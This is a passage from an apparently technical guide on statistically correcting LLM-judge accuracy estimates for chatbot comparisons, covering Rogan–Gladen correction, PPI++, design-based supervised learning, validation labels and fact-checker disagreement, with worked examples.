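The reference labels also have to be right, because correcting toward unreliable labels can make a result worse. OpenAI's judge accepted about 89% of claims from GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, and people agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked. If those claims were typical and the people's labels were always correct, J could be at most about 0.31, and dividing by it would turn the 3.3-point gap between the chatbots into more than ten points. A gap that large is hard to believe, especially since OpenAI's staff thought the judge had caught more real errors than the people had.

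### How uncertain the corrected accuracy is

Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy, which follows Rogan and Gladen's original formula:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of claims that only the judge checked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of inaccurate and accurate claims in the validation sample. The three terms represent uncertainty in the share judged accurate, the specificity and the sensitivity, in that order. Dividing by J² multiplies all three by 1.8 when J is 0.75, by 4 when it is 0.5 and by 25 when it is 0.2.

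Suppose the judge checks 1,000 claims from each of chatbots A and B, and people label a random 200 more from each. With sensitivity and specificity estimated separately for each chatbot, the corrected gap is zero on average, but its 95% margin of error is 9.5 points. The raw gap had a margin of only four points, but around the wrong value. Even if the judge checked unlimited claims, the corrected gap's margin would fall only to about eight points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

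A margin of three points would take about 1,440 human labels per chatbot, more than the roughly 1,370 that researchers would need if they ignored the judge and calculated accuracy from human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though labels from a random sample also give a direct estimate of the chatbot's accuracy. The estimator is most useful when the validation claims are not a random sample of the study's claims but the judge has the same error rates on both.

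Lee and colleagues calculated when a corrected judge gives a more precise result than the same number of human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, and the requirement rises as true accuracy moves away from 50%. By their formula, both must be at least 89% when 80% of claims are accurate, and 93% when 90% are. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users pick the better of two anonymous chatbots' answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

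### Testing the correction

Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that works better with small samples. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each count before calculating sensitivity and specificity, so a judge that got ten out of ten right isn't treated as perfect.

They tested it on a simulated judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, using 1,000 judged claims and 200 human-labeled ones. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. The intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every level. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never did, except at a few levels around 75%, where this judge's two kinds of mistakes cancel out. The judge had the same error rates in both samples, so the simulation shows that the method works when its main assumption holds.

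Their rule for dividing the human labels, after a pilot, is:

m₀ = m₁ × (1/p − 1) × √(false acceptance rate / false rejection rate)

In the simulation, this rule gave shorter intervals than labeling equal numbers of accurate and inaccurate claims. For chatbots A and B, it would reduce the number of labels needed for a three-point margin from about 1,850 per chatbot to 1,430. But a simple random sample needs only 1,440, so the rule is of little use here.

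Lee and colleagues used Chatbot Arena data to estimate how often people preferred each of six chatbots over its opponents. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the human votes to correct for its errors. Over 100 random splits of the data, the correction removed most of the bias for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 95–99% of the time. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

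They then used other judges to see how often the estimates put all six chatbots in the right order:

| Judge | Votes used for the correction | Raw order correct | Corrected order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges whose raw order was nearly always wrong. GPT-4.1 already had the order mostly right, so correcting it with few labels mainly added noise, and some neighboring chatbots were only about six points apart. Using 40% of the votes made the correction precise enough to help. It also left fewer votes for the ranking, which is probably why the raw order was right less often. These judges chose the better answer rather than checking facts, so their error rates don't apply to fact-checking, but the trade-off between bias and noise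 does.

### When correcting makes the estimate worse

This trade-off determines whether to correct a comparison, and with which rates. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated gap between two chatbots when the judge checks 1,000 claims from each and people label a random 200 more. In the first row, the chatbots are 90% and 80% accurate, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 on both. The second row uses the example of chatbots A and B.

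| | Raw scores | Shared rates | Separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates, true gap of 10 points | 3.1 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Different error rates, no true gap | 10.2 | 13.6 | 4.8 |

If the error rates are the same, separate correction is worse than no correction, and shared correction is the best choice. If they differ as much as they do for A and B, shared correction is the worst choice. With 200 labels per chatbot, researchers would usually notice the ten-point difference in sensitivity between A and B but miss a three-point difference, which was enough to reverse the result in Schultzberg's example. Separate rates are the safer default because their error is mostly noise, and the confidence interval reflects that noise. With too few labels, though, the interval may be useless, as it was when Crayton corrected a comparison using 48 responses per prompt.

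The closer J is to zero, the more the correction magnifies errors in the share judged accurate. At a J of 0.1, an error of one point becomes an error of ten points. At a J of zero, the verdicts contain no information about accuracy, so no formula can recover it. Fiedler estimated a J of 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, when Mistral Large judged Gemma 3's answers to biology questions from a standard benchmark. The same judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers to questions in the same subject.

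The formula can also give impossible results. The corrected accuracy is above 100% if the judge accepts a larger share of claims than its supposed sensitivity, and below zero if it accepts a smaller share than its supposed false acceptance rate. For example, if chatbot A were 98% accurate, the judge would accept 93.5% of its claims, and the shared rates would give a corrected accuracy of 104.7%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result can mean that the error rates don't apply to the study, although a small validation sample can also produce it by chance. Lee and colleagues' published code replaces anything above 100% with 100%. This hides a possible sign that the error rates are wrong, and two very accurate chatbots could both be reported as 100% accurate, so it is better to report the original value too.

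Another problem is a validation sample with few claims of one kind. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant people in East Africa, or 5.3%, had a positive rapid test for HIV. The validation study for that test included 221 people with HIV but only 32 without it, one of whom had a false positive. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. It would have been 5.7% with no false positives among those 32 people, and about −1% with two.

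In fact-checking, inaccurate claims are usually rare in both the labeled sample and the study, so an error in specificity affects the corrected accuracy less. Among 200 randomly chosen, labeled claims from chatbot A, about 40 would be inaccurate, and the specificity would have a margin of error of 12 points. That adds only about three points of uncertainty to the corrected accuracy. The problem is worse when researchers validate a judge on mostly accurate claims and then use it on a chatbot that makes many inaccurate ones.

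### Error rates that depend on topic or style

Researchers can safely pool labels from different chatbots if the judge's error rates depend only on something they can record, such as the topic. In the earlier example, the judge's sensitivity was 0.95 on well-documented topics and 0.75 on obscure ones, and its specificity was 0.85 on both. Its acceptance rates were 79% and 63%. The corrected rates are (0.79 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 and (0.63 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.60, which both equal 80%. Averaging these rates, weighted by each chatbot's mix of topics, removes the false eight-point gap. Lee and colleagues suggest the same approach for short and long answers.

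In the test by Ameur and colleagues, using the exact error rates for each kind of attempt reduced the average error from 16.8 to 1.8 points. But researchers have to estimate these rates, and dividing the data by several features leaves few labels in each group. Ameur and colleagues also divided attempts by length, type of task and use of tools, into 48 groups. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the agents' attempts fell into groups that had at least five labeled successes and five labeled failures. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error was still 7.7 points.

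A regression needs fewer labels than estimating every group separately because it can assume, for example, that long claims raise the odds of a false rejection by the same factor on every topic. The maximum-likelihood method of TeBlunthuis and colleagues fits two equations at once. In a comparison of chatbots, one equation would use the chatbot and the topic to predict whether a claim is accurate. The other would predict the judge's verdict from the claim's accuracy, the chatbot, the topic and any features of style that affect the judge.

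The method then looks for the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. When people have labeled a claim, its contribution is the probability of that label times the probability of the judge's verdict given the label. For an unlabeled claim, the method adds up both possibilities:

P(accurate) × P(verdict if accurate) + P(inaccurate) × P(verdict if inaccurate)

Like the Rogan–Gladen formula, this method uses the human labels to estimate the judge's errors, but it also uses them as direct evidence of accuracy. In the simplest version, with separate equations for chatbots A and B and no other variables, a random sample of about 690 labels per chatbot would give a three-point margin. That is less than half of the 1,440 required by the Rogan–Gladen formula.

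TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared maximum likelihood with two other methods in their simulation of a 73% accurate classifier whose errors were related to a predictor. Only maximum likelihood gave estimates that approached the true value. Multiple imputation, which fills in the missing human labels many times and averages the results, was biased even when the classifier's errors were random. The third method used summary error rates instead of individual labels, so it could not adjust for errors related to the predictor. But maximum likelihood was much more precise than the human labels alone only when the data set was large, and its confidence intervals could be too narrow when there were few labels.

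The method also fails if the second equation leaves out something that affects the judge. When TeBlunthuis and colleagues omitted such a variable, the estimates stayed biased. They suggest considering every feature the classifier uses, which is possible for a simple classifier. A language model reads the whole claim and often several web pages, so nobody can list everything that affects its verdict. For a comparison, the most important step is to include the condition in the equation for the judge's verdict. An equation that includes only topic and length assumes that the judge treats both chatbots alike when their claims match on topic and length.

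Researchers can test this by checking whether adding the condition makes the equation fit the human-labeled claims significantly better. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend such tests, and their R package, misclassificationmodels, fits the full model. A nonsignificant result from a few hundred labels is weak evidence that the errors are equal, so it makes sense to keep the condition in the equation even when the test is not significant.

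These methods are for yes-or-no verdicts. If the judge can also answer "unsure", Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often each true category receives each verdict. They tested this on 1,000 simulated conference papers with six possible ratings and a judge that avoided extreme ratings. The judge put 633 papers in the two middle categories, where 550 belonged, and the correction reduced this to 544. But the corrected counts for those two categories varied about four times as much between repetitions as the raw counts, because the researchers had to estimate many more error rates from the same 200 labels.

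### Correcting without human labels

Some methods try to estimate the judge's error rates from its verdicts alone. For chatbots A and B, the verdicts provide only two numbers, 80% and 70%. The chatbots could be equally accurate and the judge's error rates could differ between them, or the judge could be perfect and the chatbots' accuracy could differ by ten points. Without human labels, any method that chooses between these explanations must rely on an assumption.

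Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, estimate sensitivity and specificity from the shape of the logistic curve. They assume that the true outcome and both error rates follow logistic regressions, and that at least one variable with four or more values affects the true outcome. Such a model has two mirror-image solutions that fit equally well, one with a positive J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) and one with a negative J, and they choose the positive one. The proof they cite to justify this method assumes constant error rates, but their model allows the error rates to vary.

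In simulations with 1,000 observations, a sensitivity of about 85% and a specificity of about 88%, two versions of the method estimated the main effect with biases of 1% and 5%, and a third did worse. But the simulated data followed exactly the curves that the method assumes. A real chatbot's accuracy may not follow a logistic curve as topics become more obscure, and the method could then attribute the difference to judge error. Researchers would need human labels to detect this.

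Using three judges avoids the need for such a curve. If their mistakes are unrelated once we know whether a claim is accurate, the covariance between two judges' verdicts depends only on true accuracy and their J values:

covariance of judges 1 and 2 = θ(1 − θ) × J₁ × J₂

The three pairs of judges give three such equations. A fourth equation, for how all three judges' verdicts vary together, makes it possible to solve for θ and the three J values, as long as every judge does better than chance. Repeating the calculation for each chatbot allows the error rates to differ between chatbots.

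However, AI models share many mistakes. If all three judges wrongly reject the same obscure claims, the formula treats their agreement as evidence that the claims are inaccurate. Ameur and colleagues found that the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points as they made the judges' mistakes more correlated. In another of their examples, the method estimated a success rate of 50.2% when the true rate was 52.5%. Allowing for the actual amount of dependence between the judges gave a range from 41.3% to 59.7%, which contains the true rate but is too wide for most comparisons. Researchers also can't estimate the amount of dependence from the three judges' verdicts, so they would need human labels or other outside evidence to choose it.

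## Correcting with the average gap between human and judge labels

The methods so far estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. A simpler correction needs only its average error. People label a random sample of one chatbot's claims, and researchers add the average difference between the human and judge labels to the judge's overall average:

corrected accuracy = judge's average over all claims + average of (human label − judge label) in the validation sample

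A label is 1 for "accurate" and 0 for "inaccurate". In the example with two equally accurate chatbots, the judge accepts 70% of chatbot B's claims. If people checked 200 of those claims, chosen at random, they would find about 24 false rejections and 4 false acceptances. The average gap, human label minus judge label, is (24 − 4)/200, or +10 points. Adding it to 70% gives B's true accuracy of 80%. For chatbot A, eight mistakes of each kind cancel out, so its 80% doesn't change and the false ten-point difference between the chatbots disappears.

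### Why the judge's mistakes cancel out

On average, the judge's score is the true accuracy θ plus the judge's signed error b. In a random sample of the same claims, the human label minus the judge label averages −b. Adding this average gap to the judge's score therefore gives θ on average, whatever the reason for the judge's mistakes.

This is a big advantage over correcting with error rates. In the earlier example, where the judge often failed to find evidence on obscure topics, researchers had to know every claim's topic to remove a false gap of eight points. Here the average gaps in the validation samples would be +5 points for A and +13 for B, and correcting for them would put both chatbots at 80% even if nobody had recorded the topics. The method also works for scores from 0 to 100.

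As with Rogan–Gladen, the human labels have to be correct. Researchers also have to know each claim's chance of being selected for human labeling, and that chance has to be above zero for every claim. If they label rejected claims more often than accepted ones, they have to reweight the sample as described earlier.

The labels also have to come from the same condition as the score they correct. If researchers pool equal numbers of labels from A and B, the average gap is +5 points. Adding it to both chatbots' scores gives 85% and 75%, so the false difference between them is still ten points.

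### Prediction-powered inference and PPI++

This correction is best known as prediction-powered inference, or PPI, from a 2023 paper in *Science*. If the judge alone checks N claims and people also label n others, the variance of one chatbot's corrected accuracy is:

variance = Var(judge label)/N + Var(human label − judge label)/n

To get the 95% margin of error for the difference between two chatbots with separate samples, researchers add the two variances, take the square root and multiply by 1.96. Judging more claims shrinks only the first term of each variance, so the human labels limit how precise the estimate can be.

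The second term can be larger than the variance of the human labels. If B's claims were 90% accurate and the judge had the same error rates, the variance per label would be 0.129 with the correction and 0.09 using the human labels alone, so researchers would get a more precise result without the judge.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a weight, λ:

corrected accuracy = average human label + λ × (judge's average on the other claims − judge's average in the sample)

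With λ = 1, the formula is the simple correction, and with λ = 0, it uses only the human labels. The term in brackets adjusts for chance differences between the sample and the other claims. If the judge accepts 72% of the sample but only 70% of the other claims, the sample probably contains slightly too many accurate claims, so the formula lowers the estimate by 2λ percentage points.

The weight that gives the smallest variance is:

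λ = Cov(human label, judge label) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge label)]

For yes-or-no verdicts and a very large judged pool, the algebra in Chen and colleagues implies that λ is the share of judge-accepted claims that are accurate minus the share of judge-rejected claims that are accurate. For A, 95% of accepted claims and 20% of rejected ones are accurate, so λ is 0.75. For B, the shares are 97% and 40%, so λ is 0.57.

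The estimate is unbiased for any λ that researchers choose without looking at the labels. In practice, they estimate λ from the same labels, which can introduce a small bias that disappears as the sample grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in large samples, the estimate with this λ is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

Here are the results for chatbots A and B when the judge checks a very large number of claims:

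| Method | Margin on the difference with 200 labels per chatbot | Labels per chatbot for a three-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 7.8 points | 1,370 |
| Simple correction (λ = 1) | 6.4 points | 900 |
| PPI++ | 5.6 points | 690 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | 8.1 points | 1,440 |

If the judge checks only 1,000 claims per chatbot, the margins for the simple correction and PPI++ rise to 7.4 and 6.0 points.

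The maximum-likelihood method in the previous section also needed 690 labels. Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ and maximum likelihood are equally precise in large samples, and that no other well-behaved method does better without further assumptions. They also prove that the simple correction always beats Rogan–Gladen when the judge is better than chance but imperfect. In their simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of the simple correction. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were only 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

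They then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other chatbots, using 10% of the human votes (41 to 49 votes) and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with the simple correction and 76–96 with Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ was clearly the best of the three corrections, but the judges probably added no precision, since the standard formula gives intervals of about 23–26 points for the human votes alone. That isn't surprising, because Youden's J was only 0.14 in three of the six combinations of judge and opponent.

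When a judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, a single weight may not make the best use of them. For example, a rise from 80 to 90 might reflect a much larger improvement in quality than a rise from 20 to 30. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge whose ratings had a curved relationship with true quality. PPI and PPI++ still gave valid intervals, but a method that fitted the curve gave narrower ones.

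### Estimating a difference while controlling for topic

Researchers often want to know whether one chatbot is more accurate than another on the same topics. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) extends the correction to regressions with a method called design-based supervised learning (DSL).

First, a statistical model learns to predict the human label from the judge's label and other features, such as the topic, the claim's length and the chatbot. The researchers split the data into several parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that a claim's own label never influences its prediction. Then they give every claim a corrected label:

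- For a claim that people labeled: prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection
- For any other claim: the prediction

As an illustration, suppose the prediction is simply the judge's verdict. Chatbot B made 1,000 claims, and people labeled 140 of the 700 that the judge accepted and 140 of the 300 that it rejected. The chances of selection are 0.2 and 0.467. Here is what happens to the claims:

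| Claims from chatbot B | Number | Corrected label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, with no mistake found | 696 | 1 | 696 |
| Accepted, but people found a false acceptance | 4 | 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2 = −4 | −16 |
| Rejected, with no mistake found | 244 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected, but people found a false rejection | 56 | 0 + (1 − 0)/0.467 = 2.14 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | | 800 |

The average is 80%, which is B's true accuracy. A corrected label of −4 makes no sense for a single claim, but it is that extreme because each labeled mistake also has to represent similar mistakes among the claims no human labeled.

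The last step is an ordinary regression on the corrected labels:

corrected label = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if chatbot B) + β₂ × (1 if the topic is obscure)

Here β₁ is the difference in accuracy between the chatbots after controlling for topic. Without the topic term, it is simply the difference between their corrected accuracies. Adding a product of the two variables would show whether the gap depends on the topic. For a logistic regression, DSL looks for coefficients that satisfy this equation for every predictor:

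sum over claims of (corrected label − predicted probability) × predictor = 0

PPI++ handles regressions differently. It chooses the coefficients that minimize:

misfit to the human labels + λ × (misfit to the judge's labels on the other claims − misfit to the judge's labels in the sample)

PPI++ avoids having to test possible coefficient values one by one for models such as logistic regression. The original PPI required this search, which is impractical with more than two or three coefficients.

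These methods don't need a correct model of the judge's mistakes. The maximum-likelihood method of TeBlunthuis and colleagues stays biased if its equation for the judge's verdict omits a relevant variable, but with DSL, a poor prediction model only makes the result less precise. In a simulated regression by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time, and DSL fixed this. In their tests on 18 real data sets, DSL had little bias and its intervals had proper coverage.

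### How many human labels a judge can save

In the example with A and B, the simple correction makes 200 human labels per chatbot plus the judge about as informative as 305 human labels per chatbot without the judge, which saves about a third of the labeling. PPI++ makes them about as informative as 396, which saves about half.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a general limit. With a random sample, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most:

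1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge labels for that chatbot. This is 2.3 for A and 1.75 for B. The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the two kinds of labels, and PPI++ reaches it when the judged pool is very large.

Their main theorem covers judges that agree with the human labels at least half of the time but are no more accurate than the model they evaluate. For these judges, ρ² is at most 0.5, so they can save at most half of the human labels. The limit is higher for a judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model. One that makes half as many could in theory save up to three quarters.

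The savings were usually smaller in practice. Dorner and colleagues looked at MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and human votes on chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing the verdict with the judge's probability that the answer was right raised the factor, but only to slightly above two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge. Earlier papers that used PPI to evaluate models rarely reported gains above 50%.

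The models in these tests are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on their age. Judges have improved, and so have the chatbots they evaluate. A judge with web search can do better than the chatbot it checks, because it has evidence that the chatbot may have lacked. But if a chatbot's claims are 90% accurate, the judge has to agree with people more than 90% of the time to have any chance of cutting the number of human labels needed by more than half. The median agreement in the healthcare review was 83%.

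OpenAI's check of its GPT-5 judge suggests even smaller savings. Under the assumptions that limited the judge's J to about 0.31 in the previous section, ρ² is at most 0.22, so using the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by no more than 22%.

High agreement doesn't guarantee any savings either. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's claims are accurate and a judge accepts a random 95% of them without reading them. The judge agrees with the human labels 90.5% of the time and its signed error is zero, but ρ is also zero, so it saves no labels. Agreement also limits bias only weakly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 95% agreement can misstate a chatbot's accuracy by up to five points in either direction, so it can distort the gap between two chatbots by up to ten.

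Better sampling can further reduce the number of human labels needed. For A and B, PPI++ needs 690 labels, as does a sample with the same proportion of accepted and rejected claims as the full set, because both methods use the verdict in essentially the same way. Sampling with the best split between accepted and rejected claims lowers the number to 570.

### Fiedler's test of shared corrections

Researchers who add a new chatbot to a comparison may want to reuse the human labels they have for an older one. Fiedler tested how much this reuse matters, first in simulations and then on real questions.

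In the simulations, one model was five points more accurate than the other. The judge's sensitivity equaled its specificity on each model, but both were higher on the more accurate model. When J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same rates for both models estimated the gap less accurately than the raw scores did, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Its intervals still missed the true gap too often when J differed by only 0.05, even at moderate values of J. PPI++ with human labels for each model's outputs had close to the intended coverage throughout. Rogan–Gladen with separate rates for each model avoided most of the bias but was much noisier.

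For the real data, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. The reference label was whether the final answer was correct. A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so some of the judge's "errors" may be correct judgments.

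Fiedler used the correct answers to a random third of the questions in place of human labels, and tested the methods on the rest. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen, as if Gemma were a new model that nobody had checked. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, half from each model, and the separate correction used twice as many. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

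| Subject | J for Gemma / Qwen | True lead | Raw | Shared rates | Separate rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.40 / 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | 0.09 / 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | 0.14 / 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | 0.34 / 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology, the judge accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. This made Gemma look 12.7 points less accurate than Qwen, although it was 4.8 points more accurate. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma put Gemma's accuracy at about 24%, when the true figure was 77%. With this shared correction, the 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from −49 to −19 points, so researchers would have confidently and wrongly concluded that Qwen was more accurate. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from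 −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to show which model was more accurate.

PPI++ put the right model ahead but estimated its lead at three times the true size. The interval ran from 5.9 to 23.7 points, and the true lead was just below it. The error probably came from an unlucky sample of labeled questions. When the judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the labels, and the widths of the reported intervals for sensitivity and specificity imply that Gemma got about 81% of the labeled questions right and Qwen about 68%. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, PPI++ gave a similar lead of 13.7 points, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates used the same labeled questions.

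An accurate raw gap can still be misleading. In law, the raw gap was almost exactly right, but only because the judge overestimated both models' accuracy by about 39 points.

### The ΔJ diagnostic

Fiedler proposes checking whether two models can share error rates by calculating ΔJ, the judge's J on one model minus its J on the other, with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, researchers shouldn't use the same rates for both models. In biology, ΔJ was −0.29, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, so the models clearly failed this check.

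In math, ΔJ was −0.12, with an interval from −0.25 to +0.02, which gave no clear warning that the shared correction would be wrong. Yet the models were practically tied, and the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. About 430 labeled questions per model were too few to distinguish a harmless difference in J from a harmful one.

A ΔJ of zero isn't enough either. J is 0.75 on chatbots A and B, because the judge's higher specificity on B offsets its lower sensitivity. Yet correcting both with shared rates still enlarges the false gap between them from 10 to 13.3 points, as in the previous section. The same happens if researchers have labels only for B and use them to correct A as well, which makes A appear 93.3% accurate and B 80%.

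Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. In Fiedler's results for four subjects and two judges, the interval for ΔJ excluded zero in two of the eight cases, both in biology. The interval for the difference in sensitivity or specificity excluded zero in those two cases and two others, math and engineering with Mistral Large, where the shared correction was badly wrong.

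PPI++ can't make it safe to correct one model's score with human labels collected for another. Fiedler proves that when PPI++ uses labels this way, the only weight that can make it unbiased is λ = 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator. PPI++'s advantage comes from having labels for each model. Fiedler therefore advises researchers to report whether the models shared labels, along with the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J on each model, and to weaken their conclusions when these figures are poor.

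### Which correction suits which design

Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula to PPI because researchers often have people label a validation set once and reuse it for new data with a different share of accurate claims. The average gap then changes even if the judge behaves as before.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, and a chatbot's claims are 80% accurate, so the judge accepts 78% of them. The human labels come from an older collection in which half of the claims were accurate. The judge accepted 60% of that collection, so the average gap is −10 points. The simple correction gives 78 − 10 = 68%, and PPI++ with its usual weight gives about 61%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 80%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the chatbot's claims as on the older collection.

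Fiedler found the opposite problem, with the same judge and prompt producing very different error rates on two models answering the same questions. The Rogan–Gladen correction fails here if it uses the same error rates for both models. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break their assumption.

The mathematics in the two papers is consistent, but they address different changes. Fiedler's concern seems more important for comparing chatbots or prompts, because the conditions differ in the very things that can affect a judge. Labeling a random sample from each condition avoids both problems, because the labeled claims then differ from the rest in accuracy and judge errors only by chance. Chen and colleagues assume random labeling when they rank the methods and leave changes between the validation and study data to future work, so their ranking doesn't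 apply to old or borrowed labels.

The choice depends mainly on where the labels come from:

| Available labels | Suitable correction | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from each condition | PPI++ or maximum likelihood | The human labels are right |
| Sample from each condition with more of the hard cases | Weighted average gap or DSL | The human labels are right, and researchers know every claim's chance of selection |
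| Older labels for the same chatbot | Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity haven't changed |
| Inaccurate claims added on purpose, with unknown chances of selection | Rogan–Gladen, separately for each condition | The added claims are as hard to judge as the study's own |
| Labels for only one of the two chatbots | Rogan–Gladen with shared rates, as a last resort | Sensitivity and specificity are the same for both chatbots |

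DSL is unsuitable for old labels because it requires every claim in the study to have had a chance of being selected for human labeling. If researchers must rely on error rates, they can let those rates vary between groups of claims. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate and has a version for judges whose performance varies across types of output. Letting the rates vary helps only if the groups capture whatever makes the judge treat the chatbots differently.

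Researchers can't test the assumption in the last row of the table without labeling some claims from the other chatbot. Once they have labeled a random sample of those claims, they can use PPI++ for both chatbots. With 50 labels for each, the margin of error for the difference between A and B would be about 11 points.

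## What can be concluded when human labels are disputed or too few

The corrections in the last two sections estimate the share of claims that human raters would have accepted if they had checked them all. Any mistakes the raters make therefore carry over into the corrected accuracy. Suppose that 80% of the claims from each of two chatbots, A and B, are accurate, and that raters wrongly reject 5% of A's accurate claims and 10% of B's but never accept an inaccurate one. The corrected accuracy is then 76% for A and 72% for B. This 4-point gap comes entirely from the raters' errors, and collecting more labels from them would narrow the confidence interval around the gap without removing it.

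Validation also can't reveal mistakes that the raters and the judge share. If both wrongly reject the same accurate claims from B, perhaps because they rely on the same search engine, their labels will agree and the judge will appear correct.

Mistakes that raters make equally often in both conditions do less harm because, like a judge's, they only shrink the true gap.

### How often fact-checkers agree

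Professional fact-checkers often disagree about social media posts. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied the fact-checks that X users requested from two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity. On a sample of 100 posts, fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. They agreed significantly less often with Grok (54.5%) and Perplexity (57.7%). The API versions of Grok agreed with the fact-checkers more often, at a rate not significantly lower than the fact-checkers' agreement with each other.

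The 59.3% agreement between fact-checkers that *Fact-check?* cites comes from the same study, presumably from a later version. Three fact-checkers rated 188 posts, and Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. By this measure, replacing a fact-checker with Grok-3 would hardly change the level of agreement.

Many of these disagreements are probably mild. Renault and colleagues found that when both AI systems rated the same post, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. In only 13.6% of cases did one rate it true and the other false. In the remaining third, at least one system's rating must have been somewhere in between.

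Experts also disagree when they can only answer yes or no. For *NewsBench*, a benchmark of chatbot answers about the news, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with fact-checking experience whether claims were true. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.39 on the roughly 300 test claims. If about a fifth of the labels were "false", that corresponds to agreement on roughly 80% of claims. Most disagreements were about how strict to be. One claim said that "most states" openly see the structure of the UN Security Council as a serious legitimacy problem, and the experts could agree on the evidence but not on whether it amounted to "most".

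Disagreement about strictness can bias a comparison if one condition contains more claims whose ratings depend on how strict the rater is. A chatbot's score will depend more on the raters' standards if it writes "most states" than if it names four states. Like overall agreement with a judge, overall agreement between raters doesn't show this difference, so researchers should report agreement separately for each condition.

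### Which claims fact-checkers choose and how they rate them

*Why Us and not Them?* (Andreottola and Louis-Sidois, 2025) counts PolitiFact's fact-checks of American politicians from January 2009 to January 2013. PolitiFact checked about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. It rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones half true or worse.

PolitiFact may have found a higher share of false statements among Republicans because they made more of them, or because it chose weaker statements from them. Andreottola and Louis-Sidois built a game-theoretic model in which politicians become more careful when fact-checkers watch them closely. In the model, an impartial fact-checker finds the same share of false statements on both sides, which doesn't match PolitiFact's figures. A strong bias in favor of Democrats could produce those figures. Under other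 conditions, so could a mild preference for catching Democrats, because it makes Democrats more careful. If politicians respond less to scrutiny than the model assumes, an impartial fact-checker could also find more false statements on the side that makes more of them. The figures alone therefore don't show whether PolitiFact is biased, or in which direction.

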